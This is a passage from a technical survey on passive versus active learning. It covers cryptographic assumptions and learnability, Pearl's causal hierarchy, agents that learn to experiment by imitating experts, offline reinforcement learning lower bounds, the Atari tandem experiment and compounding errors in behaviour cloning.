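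Eve's knowledge of Bob's program is a strong assumption for a theory of learning, since a learner in the world seldom has the source code of what it observes. Naor and Rothblum thought she couldn't do without it, because Bob might behave predictably for a long time and only then start to use his secret. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, proved otherwise. If one-way functions don't exist, a single efficient learner works for every efficient Bob, including one whose program it has never seen. (In their theorem, this means that feasible algorithms can invert every easy function at all large enough input lengths.)

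Hirahara and Nanashima's learner picks the round for its prediction at random. Bob may suddenly draw on an unused part of his secret in a few rounds, but they show that he can't do this often, so a random choice will probably miss those rounds. For a secret of $s$ bits, the learner needs on the order of $s/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds, compared with $s/(\epsilon^4\delta^2)$ for Naor and Rothblum's efficient Eve. With 128 bits and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is 128,000 rounds instead of 128 million.

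The method goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It predicts the next message with a mixture of all programs. A program of $d$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-d}$, so shorter programs count for more. If Bob's program and secret together take $d$ bits to describe, the mixture gives any record at least about $2^{-d}$ times the probability that Bob's program gives it.

This limits the mixture's total error. Let $\mathrm{KL}_i$ be the extra surprise, in bits, that someone who relies on the mixture should expect in round $i$, compared with someone who knows Bob's program and secret. Over $m$ rounds,

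$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}_i \le O(d).$$

The extra surprise per round averages at most about $d/m$. If $m$ is on the order of $d/(\epsilon^2\delta)$, the extra surprise in a random round is below $\epsilon^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. By a standard inequality, the prediction in that round is then within $\epsilon$ of the right one.

Solomonoff's original mixture isn't computable, so Hirahara and Nanashima limit each program to a fixed number of steps. They use the ability to invert easily computed functions to sample from the programs that fit the record. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested this in 1990 but left out the details.

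#### What becomes learnable

The same approach covers labelled examples. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that the following statements are equivalent, so either all of them hold or none does:

- One-way functions do not exist.
- An efficient learner can impersonate any efficient Bob, even without knowing his program.
- An efficient learner can predict labels almost as well as the best possible rule, from random examples alone.
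- An efficient learner with membership queries can do slightly better than chance on functions that a known efficient process picks, when inputs are uniformly random.

The last two learning statements hold on average over the secrets that an efficient process might draw, not for every secret. Learners with queries and learners with random examples differ sharply in constructions that assume pseudorandom functions exist, and the equivalence of these statements means that such a difference requires some assumption of this kind. If one-way functions don't exist, a passive learner can feasibly match a learner with queries on any task of this kind whose environment is feasible to run, provided that a reasonable number of examples contains enough information to determine the answer.

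Hirahara and Nanashima therefore propose renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica". The name may be too optimistic, because their learner can take exponential time on secrets that have short descriptions but take a very long time to compute from them. An efficient process almost never produces such a secret, but the theorem gives no fast way to learn from one that does occur. They also point out that an agent that plans its actions has to solve optimisation problems, which might remain hard in Pessiland even though prediction is easy.

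### Which results depend on which assumption

The statistical barriers in the table need no assumption about hardness, so they would remain even if P equalled NP.

| Result | Barrier | Assumption | Does it survive if the assumption fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the worn lock takes a fixed list of 9,000 guesses, but only forty adaptive ones | Statistical | None | Needs none |
| Random examples leave a learner at chance when the labels reveal a key only on a few special inputs, while queries succeed | Computational | One-way functions | No, a passive learner succeeds for nearly all keys |
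| Noisy parities are easy with queries and infeasible from random examples | Computational | Noisy parities are hard | No |
| Finite automata are infeasible to learn from random examples | Computational | Any one of several, including the security of well-known public-key systems | Yes, while any of the others holds |
| Queries don't help with DNF formulas under arbitrary distributions | Computational | One-way functions that resist a stronger attacker | Unknown |
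| One round of private questions isn't enough for masked parity or large-margin classifiers | Statistical | None | Needs none |
| Reinforcement learning needs more batches as the horizon grows | Statistical | None | Needs none |
| An agent has to keep probing a bit that keeps changing, or read someone else's probes | Statistical | None | Needs none |
| Reading another agent's encrypted probes doesn't help | Computational | Public-key encryption | No, the reader can decrypt them |
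| Watching the Teacher in Kosoy's game doesn't reveal the goal | Computational | Public-key encryption | No, the Student can read the unopened message |
| An efficient Eve can't impersonate every efficient Bob | Computational | One-way functions | No, she can impersonate any of them |

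## Cause and effect from observation and from experiment

Many questions about cause and effect cannot be answered from observation alone, however much a learner observes and however fast it computes, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations.

### Two machines with the same record

A machine has two lamps, X and Y. Once a minute, both come on or both go off, with equal probability. Two designs could produce this behavior. In one, a fair coin inside the machine sets X, and a wire makes Y copy it. In the other, there is no wire, and one hidden coin sets both lamps. A log of a billion minutes is equally probable under either design, so a learner that only watches ends up with the same odds between the two designs as it started with.

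To find out, the learner has to intervene by setting X to 1 instead of waiting for the coin to do it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X=1)$ to distinguish it from observing that $X=1$.

| Design | Y is on when the learner sees X on | Y is on when the learner switches X on |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | Always | Always |
| A hidden coin sets both | Always | Half the time |

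If the learner switches X on and Y stays off even once, Y isn't copying X. The probability that Y comes on in all of five experiments is 1 if a wire makes Y copy X, and $1/2^5$, or 1/32, if a hidden coin sets Y. A learner that starts with even odds and sees this result ends with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the wire.

The learner could plan all five experiments in advance, and somebody else could run them. A passive learner would learn just as much from reading the results, as long as the log records that someone switched X on. Without that record, the learner can't distinguish those five minutes from any others with both lamps on.

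Ordinary observation narrows down the answer. In half of all minutes, X and Y both come on without intervention, so switching X on in those minutes would have changed nothing. The log doesn't show what would have happened in the other half if X had been switched on. The probability that Y is on after $do(X=1)$ must therefore be between 1/2 and 1. One of the two designs gives 1/2 and the other gives 1.

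### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this gap between seeing and doing is general. In their models, a rule computes each observed variable from other variables and unobserved random factors. The models have finitely many observed variables and no causal loops. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

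A fully specified model of this kind determines the answers to questions at three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question about a drug is how many of the patients who took it survived. A doing question is how many would survive if everyone had to take it. An imagining question is whether a particular patient who took it and died would have lived without it.

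A higher level collapses into a lower one, for a given model, if every model that gives the same answers at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any such collapse occurs have measure zero. If each model is a point in a space of possible answers, these models take up no volume in that space, just as a line drawn on a square takes up no area. Such models exist, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

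The theorem has no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing, only for the step from doing to imagining. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces the same observations but a different result for some intervention. If the variables are related, a single hidden factor that sets all of them, like the hidden coin, can reproduce the whole pattern. If they are unrelated, one can add a causal link without changing the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that more computing time and more data of the same kind make no difference. Describing the system in coarser terms doesn't help either, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for simplified, higher-level models.

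Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half of all patients recover and half die, whether or not doctors treat them. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. Every trial gives the same result in both cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Yet a patient who died after treatment would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that no statistical test, even with unlimited experiments, could verify an assumption strong enough to settle all questions of this kind.

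The theorem establishes only that observations leave some causal question open, so they may still settle many others. It also allows every model that fits the observations, but a learner that knows something about the mechanism can rule out most of those models.

### When observation is enough

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that inferring causes requires assumptions beyond those needed to find associations. Whether a learner needs experiments therefore depends on whether it has good grounds for those assumptions.

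#### Knowing what influences what

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hospital where a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the rest. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

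If the doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent of patients would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to no one. Yet the drug looks very effective in the hospital's records, where 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. The treated group does better because it consists mostly of resistant patients.

Now suppose the learner knows that doctors assign treatment by blood pressure and otherwise at random. Within each blood-pressure group, the records then work like a randomised trial.

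| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

The learner averages over the groups, weighting each by its share of all patients. With $Y$ for survival, $x$ for the treatment and $z$ for blood pressure,

$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

This gives 25 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without it, which are the right answers. The learner had to know how the doctors decided, but it didn't have to treat anyone or know who was resistant. The same records fit a world in which a hidden factor sets blood pressure, treatment and survival together and the drug has no effect, so about 44 per cent of patients survive whatever the doctors do.

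If the learner knows which variables influence which, and no hidden factor influences two of them, it can compute the effect of any intervention from observations alone. With hidden common causes, it can do this only in some cases. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same causal graph and the same observations, but $do(X=1)$ makes $Y=1$ with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Algorithms can often determine whether an effect can be computed. Bareinboim (2025) describes an engine that takes a causal question, a set of assumptions and the available data, and reports whether the assumptions and data determine the answer.

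#### The shape of the noise

Sometimes the learner can work out the direction of cause and effect from the data. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. Whatever X is, the difference between Y and X is equally likely to be any number from one to six. X is not a linear function of Y plus independent noise, because X must be six when Y is twelve but can be any number from one to six when Y is seven. A learner that knows the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise can therefore tell that X is the cause.

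Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that observations alone determine a model if its relationships are linear, it has no hidden common causes and its noise is not Gaussian (does not follow the bell curve). If the noise is Gaussian, both directions of cause and effect can fit the observations equally well. A learner that wrongly assumes there are no hidden common causes may reach a definite but false answer.

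#### Experiments that nobody planned

Some interventions happen without an experimenter, and researchers call them natural experiments. If a fault in the machine occasionally jams lamp X on, and the log records when, a learner can check whether Y comes on at those times too. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a classifier that predicts labels from features. If an outside change to the labels also changes the features, then the labels must influence the features. The learner has to know that the change acted on the labels and could affect the features only through them.

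### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Pearl concluded that his hierarchy keeps machine-learning systems based on statistics from "reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations". Lampinen and colleagues quote this passage and reply that the data a learner receives passively may include experiments. Someone who reads about an experiment in a scientific paper still receives experimental results, even though someone else ran the experiment. Lampinen and colleagues tested this reply with their agent, which learned by imitating an expert experimenter.

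The argument behind the test has two steps. Suppose that the expert always begins by setting each variable in turn,

$$do(X_1 = x_1),\ \dots,\ do(X_n = x_n),$$

and then uses the results to choose the actions that best achieve its goal. The opening routine is the same whatever the causal structure is, so a learner that has copied it can carry it out anywhere. On a new structure, the routine produces the experimental data that observation could not supply. The learner then needs a rule that turns those results into a good action, and the hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent it from learning such a rule from examples.

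This shows that the agent can get the information it needs, but it doesn't show that a neural network will learn a rule that works on unfamiliar structures. The routine also reveals the structure only approximately when each variable gets a single noisy trial. In the experiments, the agent could set a variable to 4 or −4, so a link of strength 0.1 would shift the next variable by about 0.4, which is less than the typical noise.

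#### The tests with five and ten variables

Lampinen and colleagues therefore kept one kind of link between the five variables, A to E, out of the training records. In all 1,277 training structures, D had no influence on E, even through other variables. In the tests, D did influence E, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. In the harder of the two tests, D was the best variable to set. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design indicated that D could behave like A.

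The agent did nearly as well as possible in both tests, and it made the optimal choice significantly more often than four simpler rules did. One of these rules repeated the trial that had changed E the most, reversing its sign if E had fallen, and two others used only correlations. However, Lampinen and colleagues had made the effect easy to find in these tests by strengthening the links from the best variable to E and weakening the competing ones.

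Lampinen and colleagues report that the agent needed varied records to generalise well. It did less well when they cut the number of training structures to 428, and poorly with 195. An agent trained only on linear relationships still earned over 75 per cent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones. Another version had ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered. The agent learned to set each marked variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations of five that were absent from its training.

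The agent still had to intervene at test time, although watching the variables was better than having no information. The records also included everything the expert knew. If an expert acts on knowledge that is missing from its records, a model that imitates it may later mistake its own actions for evidence.

#### Explanations and a language model

In a more complex task, the agent saw a room of objects as an image. Picking up the odd one out earned a reward only if it differed in the right feature, which was colour, shape or texture depending on the episode. The agent first had three trials in which it could change a feature of one object and see whether picking up the odd one out earned a reward. Then it had to make a final choice without changing anything. Again the agent learned from an expert's records, and it coped with new combinations of features and with harder experiments than any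 in training. It learned much better if it also had to predict written explanations of the results.

Explanations could even resolve ambiguity in the other data. In one set of training records, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape relied on shape in the later test, and those trained on explanations about colour or texture relied on those features. Because the agents relied on whichever feature the explanations described, a wrong explanation would presumably have misled them just as effectively.

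Lampinen and colleagues also tried a written version of the game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the correct feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla then played games in which the third feature was correct. It could solve these when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither.

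The result depended on the examples. For each condition, the researchers drew ten possible prompts and kept the one that scored best on twenty games with the two familiar features. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, Chinchilla did worse, and drastically worse when texture was the missing feature. The expert always tried texture last, so those examples never showed it trying texture or failing more than once. A passively trained model could extend a short experimental routine in a game with only three objects and three features, which is much easier than designing a study. That is still enough to refute the claim that passive training rules out any such ability. Human writing also contains many records of experiments that a model could learn from.

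### What an agent must know to cope with change

Lampinen's agent handled new causal structures by experimenting on them. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can cope with a change without experimenting must already have learned the causal structure of its environment, at least approximately.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on the environment. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting it by a constant, or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent knows what the intervention was but can't retrain. For all such tasks except a set of measure zero, if the agent's decisions are optimal after every such intervention, they determine the full causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that influences the reward.

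The two lamps give an idea of the proof. Let $p$ be the probability that Y is on after someone switches X on. An agent bets on whether Y is on or off, and wins one point if it is right. Now someone switches X on with probability $q$, and otherwise switches Y off. Y is then on with probability $qp$, so an optimal agent bets on "on" only if $qp$ is above one half. If the agent changes its bet at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be

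$$\frac{1}{2q} = 0.8.$$

The agent's bets reveal the result of an experiment on X. In the proof, finding such switching points across many mixtures of interventions yields the whole causal model.

An agent that is not quite optimal reveals the model less precisely. If it can lose up to 0.1 points on average compared with the best bet, it could switch anywhere from $q = 0.56$ to $q = 0.69$, which would put $p$ between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt proved that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after these interventions.

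Together with the hierarchy theorem, this limits what passive learning can guarantee. A learner that has only watched the lamps can't be sure of betting well on Y when someone switches X on, however it was trained. But Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns what the agent knows, which it could have learned from other people's experiments. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She has to know how the treatment affects their illnesses, but she could have read about it.

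The theorem applies only to an agent that does well after interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. A system that has to cope only with the changes that actually occur might need much less causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt expect. The theorem also counts an agent as having learned a causal model if its policy contains the same information, so the network need not contain anything that looks like a causal graph. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers a classifier but not a robot whose movements change what it sees next. Richens and Everitt think they could extend the result to such cases.

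## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

A robot's movements change what it sees next, so one mistake can take it into situations that are missing from its training data. Reinforcement learning usually models such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect,

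$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the policy earns $t$ steps after the start. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Other versions of the theory drop the discount and stop after $H$ steps.

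An online learner chooses its policy for each episode after seeing what happened in the earlier ones. An offline learner gets $n$ records of actions it didn't choose, each listing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It must return a policy whose value is within some $\epsilon$ of the best possible value, $V^*$. The theory normally assumes that the state includes everything that affects the outcome. A recorded action then has the same effect as it would if the learner took it, so the hidden common causes of the last section don't arise. The learner still has no data on actions that nobody took.

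### Actions that nobody took

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in A. Going left takes it to B, where it earns one point. Going right takes it to C, where one of two actions earns a point and the other earns nothing. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action in C earns the point. The dataset covers both moves from A and what happens in B, but it includes no actions taken in C.

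Both versions produce the same data, so any estimate of the value of one of the actions in C is wrong by at least half a point in one version, however much data there is. The learner can still get the best possible reward by going to B. Zhan and colleagues use the example to show how an algorithm can fail to learn this even with unlimited data and the correct value of every state. C is worth a point to an agent that acts well there, so going right looks as good as going left, but the algorithm doesn't know how to act well in C.

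Now suppose that B gives a reward of only 0.6. The best policy goes to C and gets a reward of 1. An offline learner that goes to C has to guess which action is rewarded and averages 0.5, so it does better to choose B, which gives 0.4 less than the best policy. An online learner needs only one visit to C, because trying either action reveals which one is rewarded.

Yin and colleagues give a general bound on this loss by treating every unrecorded action as a dead end with no further reward. If the reward at each step is at most one point, the loss that no amount of data can remove is at most about the average number of steps the best policy takes from its first unrecorded action to the end of the episode.

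### Coverage and pessimism

The simplest way to rule out this loss is to assume full coverage, which means the dataset includes every action in every state that any policy could reach. With enough such data and a modest number of states, a learner can work out the value of every policy. But real records seldom have full coverage. Doctors, for example, don't try every treatment on every kind of patient.

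A weaker condition is enough to find a good policy. The dataset has to cover only the states and actions that one optimal policy $\pi^*$ would produce. Theorists measure this kind of coverage by the ratio

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $d^D(s,a)$ is how often the pair appears in the data. For an environment with $S$ states and $H$ steps, Yin and colleagues give a bound on the loss of about $\sqrt{H^3 S C^*/n}$ after $n$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, ten steps and $C^* = 4$, the learner needs about 160,000 episodes to get within half a point of a possible ten.

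The coverage condition can hold even when learning from a fixed dataset is impractical. In the chain of twenty steps where one wrong action ends the episode, random behaviour occasionally produces the optimal sequence, so the condition holds. But $C^*$ is $2^{20}$, about a million, and the learner needs a correspondingly large log. An online learner that remembers which actions ended earlier episodes needs at most twenty-one attempts to complete the chain.

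A learner with partial coverage also has to avoid being misled by estimates based on little data. The usual method is pessimism, which subtracts a larger penalty from more uncertain estimates. Suppose one treatment worked for 70 per cent of 10,000 patients and another worked for all four patients who received it. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients treated, the first scores 0.69 and the second 0.5, so the learner picks the first. Without the penalty, a learner comparing many rare treatments would tend to pick whichever had the luckiest results. Other forms of pessimism penalise the learner for departing from the behaviour in the dataset.

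An online learner often favours uncertain actions, because it will find out if it was wrong. An offline learner gets no such correction, but pessimism, which means avoiding uncertain actions, isn't always better offline. Yin and colleagues report that in the simplest problems, with a single decision and no later states, optimistic and pessimistic rules have equally good worst-case guarantees. Pessimism does better if the data include the good actions often, and optimism may do better if they include them rarely.

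### When there are too many states to cover

These guarantees grow weaker as the number of states grows, and a robot's camera can produce more images than any dataset could hold. The learner then has to generalise. A common assumption is that the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and acting well afterwards, is linear:

$$Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta.$$

The learner knows the $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ and has to find the $d$ weights $\theta$. In ordinary regression, $d$ well-chosen data points without noise would be enough. But an offline learner doesn't observe values. It observes a reward $r$ and a next state, and the value it wants depends on the unknown value of that next state. Writing $\phi'$ for the features of the next state and the action taken there, each record gives the equation

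$$(\phi - \gamma\phi')\cdot\theta = r.$$

The subtraction can remove the information the learner needs. Suppose there is one feature, with weight $\theta$, which equals $\gamma$ in state X and 1 in state Y, and X leads to Y with no reward. Every record from X gives the equation $(\gamma - \gamma)\theta = 0$, which is true for every $\theta$. Even a million records from X therefore provide no information about $\theta$, although the feature is non-zero in X.

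Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study larger versions of this problem, in which the learner estimates the value of a given policy. They vary how evenly the data cover the features. At one level of coverage, no amount of data is enough, as Philip Amortila and others had already shown. With better coverage, even the most even possible, the number of samples the learner needs grows exponentially with the number of features, $d$. For tasks of fixed length $H$, they cite a proof by Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade that the number can grow like $(d/2)^H$, which is ten billion for twenty features and ten steps.

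Covering the states well doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Dylan Foster and others in which no method succeeds with a polynomial amount of data, even though the data cover what every policy would do and the learner's model can represent every policy's value. Zhan and colleagues get around this by also assuming that the learner has a set of candidate functions, one of which gives the correct ratio of how often a good policy takes each action to how often the data include it. A polynomial amount of data is then enough if it covers that one policy, which is the best policy for a slightly altered goal that penalises straying from the data.

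### An environment that defeats every dataset chosen in advance

Some of these failures could come from a poor dataset. The environments behind the earlier lower bounds for linear values have few states and actions, so a dataset with one exact record of each action in each state would be enough to solve them. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a good enough dataset always exists. In his setting, an oracle picks the best data to collect, knowing how the learner works and every environment it might face. The oracle doesn't know which environment is real, and it can't change its plan as results come in. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for every action in the dataset, as if each had been repeated infinitely often.

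His hard environment has a start state, a middle state and an end state. Apart from one special action, an action is a list of $d$ non-negative numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length at most one. A hidden arrow $w$ of length exactly one sets the rules. After action $a$, the agent moves to the middle state with probability

$$\min\left(\frac{a \cdot w}{\gamma},\, 1\right),$$

and otherwise the episode ends. In the middle state it chooses another arrow under the same rules. The environment comes in two versions. In the first, action $a$ earns a reward of $\max(a \cdot w - \gamma,\, 0)$, and in the second it earns nothing. The special action, available only at the start, pays half a point and ends the episode.

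In the first version, the best choice is to play $w$ at every step. The episode then never ends, and each step earns $1-\gamma$ points, for a discounted total of one point. In the second version, the best choice is the special action. An arrow $a$ has value $a \cdot w$ in the first version and zero in the second, so a linear model fits both perfectly.

The two versions differ only in the rewards for arrows that point almost exactly the same way as $w$, within about eight degrees when $\gamma = 0.99$. These directions form a spherical cap, which in a space of many dimensions is a tiny fraction of all directions. The oracle isn't told where the cap is, so it has to include enough arrows to put at least one in every possible cap. For $d = 21$, Zanette's bound comes to about 275 billion arrows. With fewer, every reward in the dataset is zero in both versions for some $w$. The learner can then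 only guess, and it loses half a point if it guesses wrong.

An online learner needs 22 actions. It first plays 21 arrows of length $\gamma$, each along a different axis. The probability of reaching the middle state after the $i$th arrow equals the $i$th component of $w$, so after all 21 the learner knows where the cap is. It then plays $w$ itself and sees whether it gets a reward. If it saw only whether each attempt reached the middle state, not the probability, it would have to repeat each of the first 21 actions perhaps a few hundred times, for a total still far below 275 billion.

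The offline learner can also find $w$ from a dataset containing those same 21 arrows. It then knows exactly which action to ask about, but it can no longer ask. The online learner's advantage is that it can choose one more question after seeing the first answers, so two rounds of questions are enough. As in the tasks with membership queries, another learner could solve the environment by reading the online learner's 22-line log.

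More samples of the same actions would not help, because the learner already has exact information about them. Zanette points out that standard designs for regression experiments fail in this kind of problem because they use at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct points, or 231 when $d = 21$.

The separation depends on the task having no fixed end. If the task lasted exactly $H$ steps, a learner with exact data on $dH$ well-chosen actions could work backwards from the last step and find all the values. The environment is also contrived, with its only informative reward in a region that almost any dataset would miss. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for offline learning with linear values, but it doesn't show that the informative rewards in ordinary tasks are this easy to miss.

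### Adding a little interaction

In practice, a learner with a large dataset can often interact with the environment a little as well. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) ask how few online episodes a learner needs if it already has a dataset. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, a stronger condition than Zanette's. Their algorithm explores the parts of the environment that the dataset covers poorly and that could matter to a good policy. They prove that it uses close to the smallest possible number of online episodes, and they give an example in which combining offline data with online episodes works better than using either alone.

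Whether a dataset helps depends on whether the episodes used to collect it are counted. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano contrast their result with a 2021 proof by Tengyang Xie and others, in which the learner starts with no records but can run an existing policy at any time, and every episode counts toward the total. In the worst case, combining episodes from that policy with episodes of the learner's own exploration is no better than choosing one kind and using only that.

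In 2022, Yuda Song and colleagues proposed another combination, called "hybrid" reinforcement learning. According to Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, the method avoids the exploration calculations that make many online algorithms impractical, and needs only a routine for fitting functions to data. But its guarantee gets worse as $C^*$ grows, so with a poor dataset it can be weaker than the guarantee for learning online from scratch.

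Online episodes also let a learner check whether its policy is nearly optimal. In the three-state example where B gives a reward of 0.6, suppose that neither action in C gives any reward. A pessimistic offline learner goes to B, which is the best policy, but it cannot confirm this, because confirming that a policy is nearly optimal also requires data on the alternatives. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that a dataset can have enough coverage to find a good policy but too little to verify that the policy is good.

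### The tandem experiment

The theorems concern the best possible learner, but an experiment with neural networks shows how well a standard learner does with data it did not collect itself. Its design follows a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled the movements of two kittens. One kitten walked, and an apparatus carried the other along the same path, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour.

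Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), did the same with two networks learning to play Atari video games. Each network takes the screen image as input and estimates the value of every available action. The active network plays, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. A memory stores the active network's latest million steps. Both networks train on the same samples from that memory, in the same order, with the same learning algorithm (Double DQN). They differ only in their random initial settings and in which one plays. The passive network has one advantage over the passive kitten, because its data include the actions as well as the images.

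After every million steps, the researchers had each network play alone and recorded its score. Each run lasted 200 million steps, with at least five runs on each of four main games. The algorithm largely solves two of these, Breakout and Pong, while Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder for it. The passive network generally failed to learn to play well from the data that had been enough for the active network. Ostrovski and colleagues present this gap as learning curves for each game, not as a single number. They also ran all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, three times each. Halfway through training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states encountered, on average.

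#### What caused the gap

One possible cause was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimate of the next state's value as part of its training target, so errors can compound. To test this, the researchers gave the passive network the active network's targets instead. The passive network stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but the performance gap shrank only slightly, and the passive network still failed in all but the easiest games.

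The data mattered more. The passive network came closer to the active network's score when the active one took random actions more often. The game also sometimes repeated the previous action at random, but this made no real difference, presumably because it didn't add new choices to the data. Letting the passive network sample from the last four million steps instead of one million mostly delayed its failure.

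In a harsher version, the researchers trained one network until it played well, made a copy, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, its play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. The appendix of *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant in which the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning without bootstrapping. The copy's predictions on the data became accurate, but its play still collapsed.

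A good player seldom takes bad actions, so its data contain little about them. A network trained on these data must still assign a value to every action, so it extrapolates, and some of its estimates are too high. When it plays, it picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often one of these overestimates. The active network also overrates some actions, but it then takes them, gets poor results and trains on those results. The passive network trains on the same data but overrates different actions, so the data don't correct its errors.

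The network's design also affected the gap between the passive and active networks. In a simple pole-balancing task, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. In the Atari games, the passive network did about as well as the active one when the two shared the first four of their five layers and the passive network trained only its last. More training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.

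#### A share of its own data

The researchers then also let the passive network play and mixed its own experience into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when this experience made up 10 to 20 per cent of the data, and disappeared when it made up half.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that learning to act with deep networks mostly requires generating some of one's own experience, unless something else strongly constrains the learning. Double DQN lacks one such constraint, pessimism, so it doesn't lower uncertain value estimates as an offline algorithm would. A much broader dataset can also help. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had earlier trained Atari agents offline with strong results, using the whole record of another agent's training, and Ostrovski and colleagues think the difference in dataset size explains why their own results differed. The experiment therefore shows that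 data good enough for one learner can be inadequate for an identical one, but it doesn't show that a network has to act in order to learn.

In 2024, Zhixuan Lin and colleagues found the problem in agents that do act. They studied groups of agents that explore in different ways and pool their data. Individual members could play worse than an agent trained alone, which the researchers attributed largely to the small share of each member's training data that came from its own play.

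## Imitating demonstrations and correcting one's own errors

A learner that imitates a demonstrator doesn't have to estimate how good untried actions are. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, it takes whatever action it predicts the demonstrator would take. It needs no reward and doesn't have to infer the goal behind the actions, but its mistakes can still lead it into situations that its data doesn't cover.

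### Why small errors compound

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each of which can cost up to one point. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the copier picks a different action from the demonstrator a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. The chance that it departs from the demonstrator at some point in an episode is then at most $\epsilon H$. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where it could get everything wrong and lose up to $H$ points. The expected loss is therefore at most

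$$\epsilon H \times H = \epsilon H^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, this comes to 10 points, because one episode in ten could go wrong from the start. If each error reduced the score by only one point, the expected loss would be $\epsilon H$, or 0.1 points.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the loss really does grow this way. One task that fits it is to keep repeating the last symbol, which is a 0 or a 1. The copier gets this wrong once in a thousand steps. A wrong symbol becomes the input to the next step, so the copier goes on repeating it until another error happens to switch it back. The expected number of wrong symbols is

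$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

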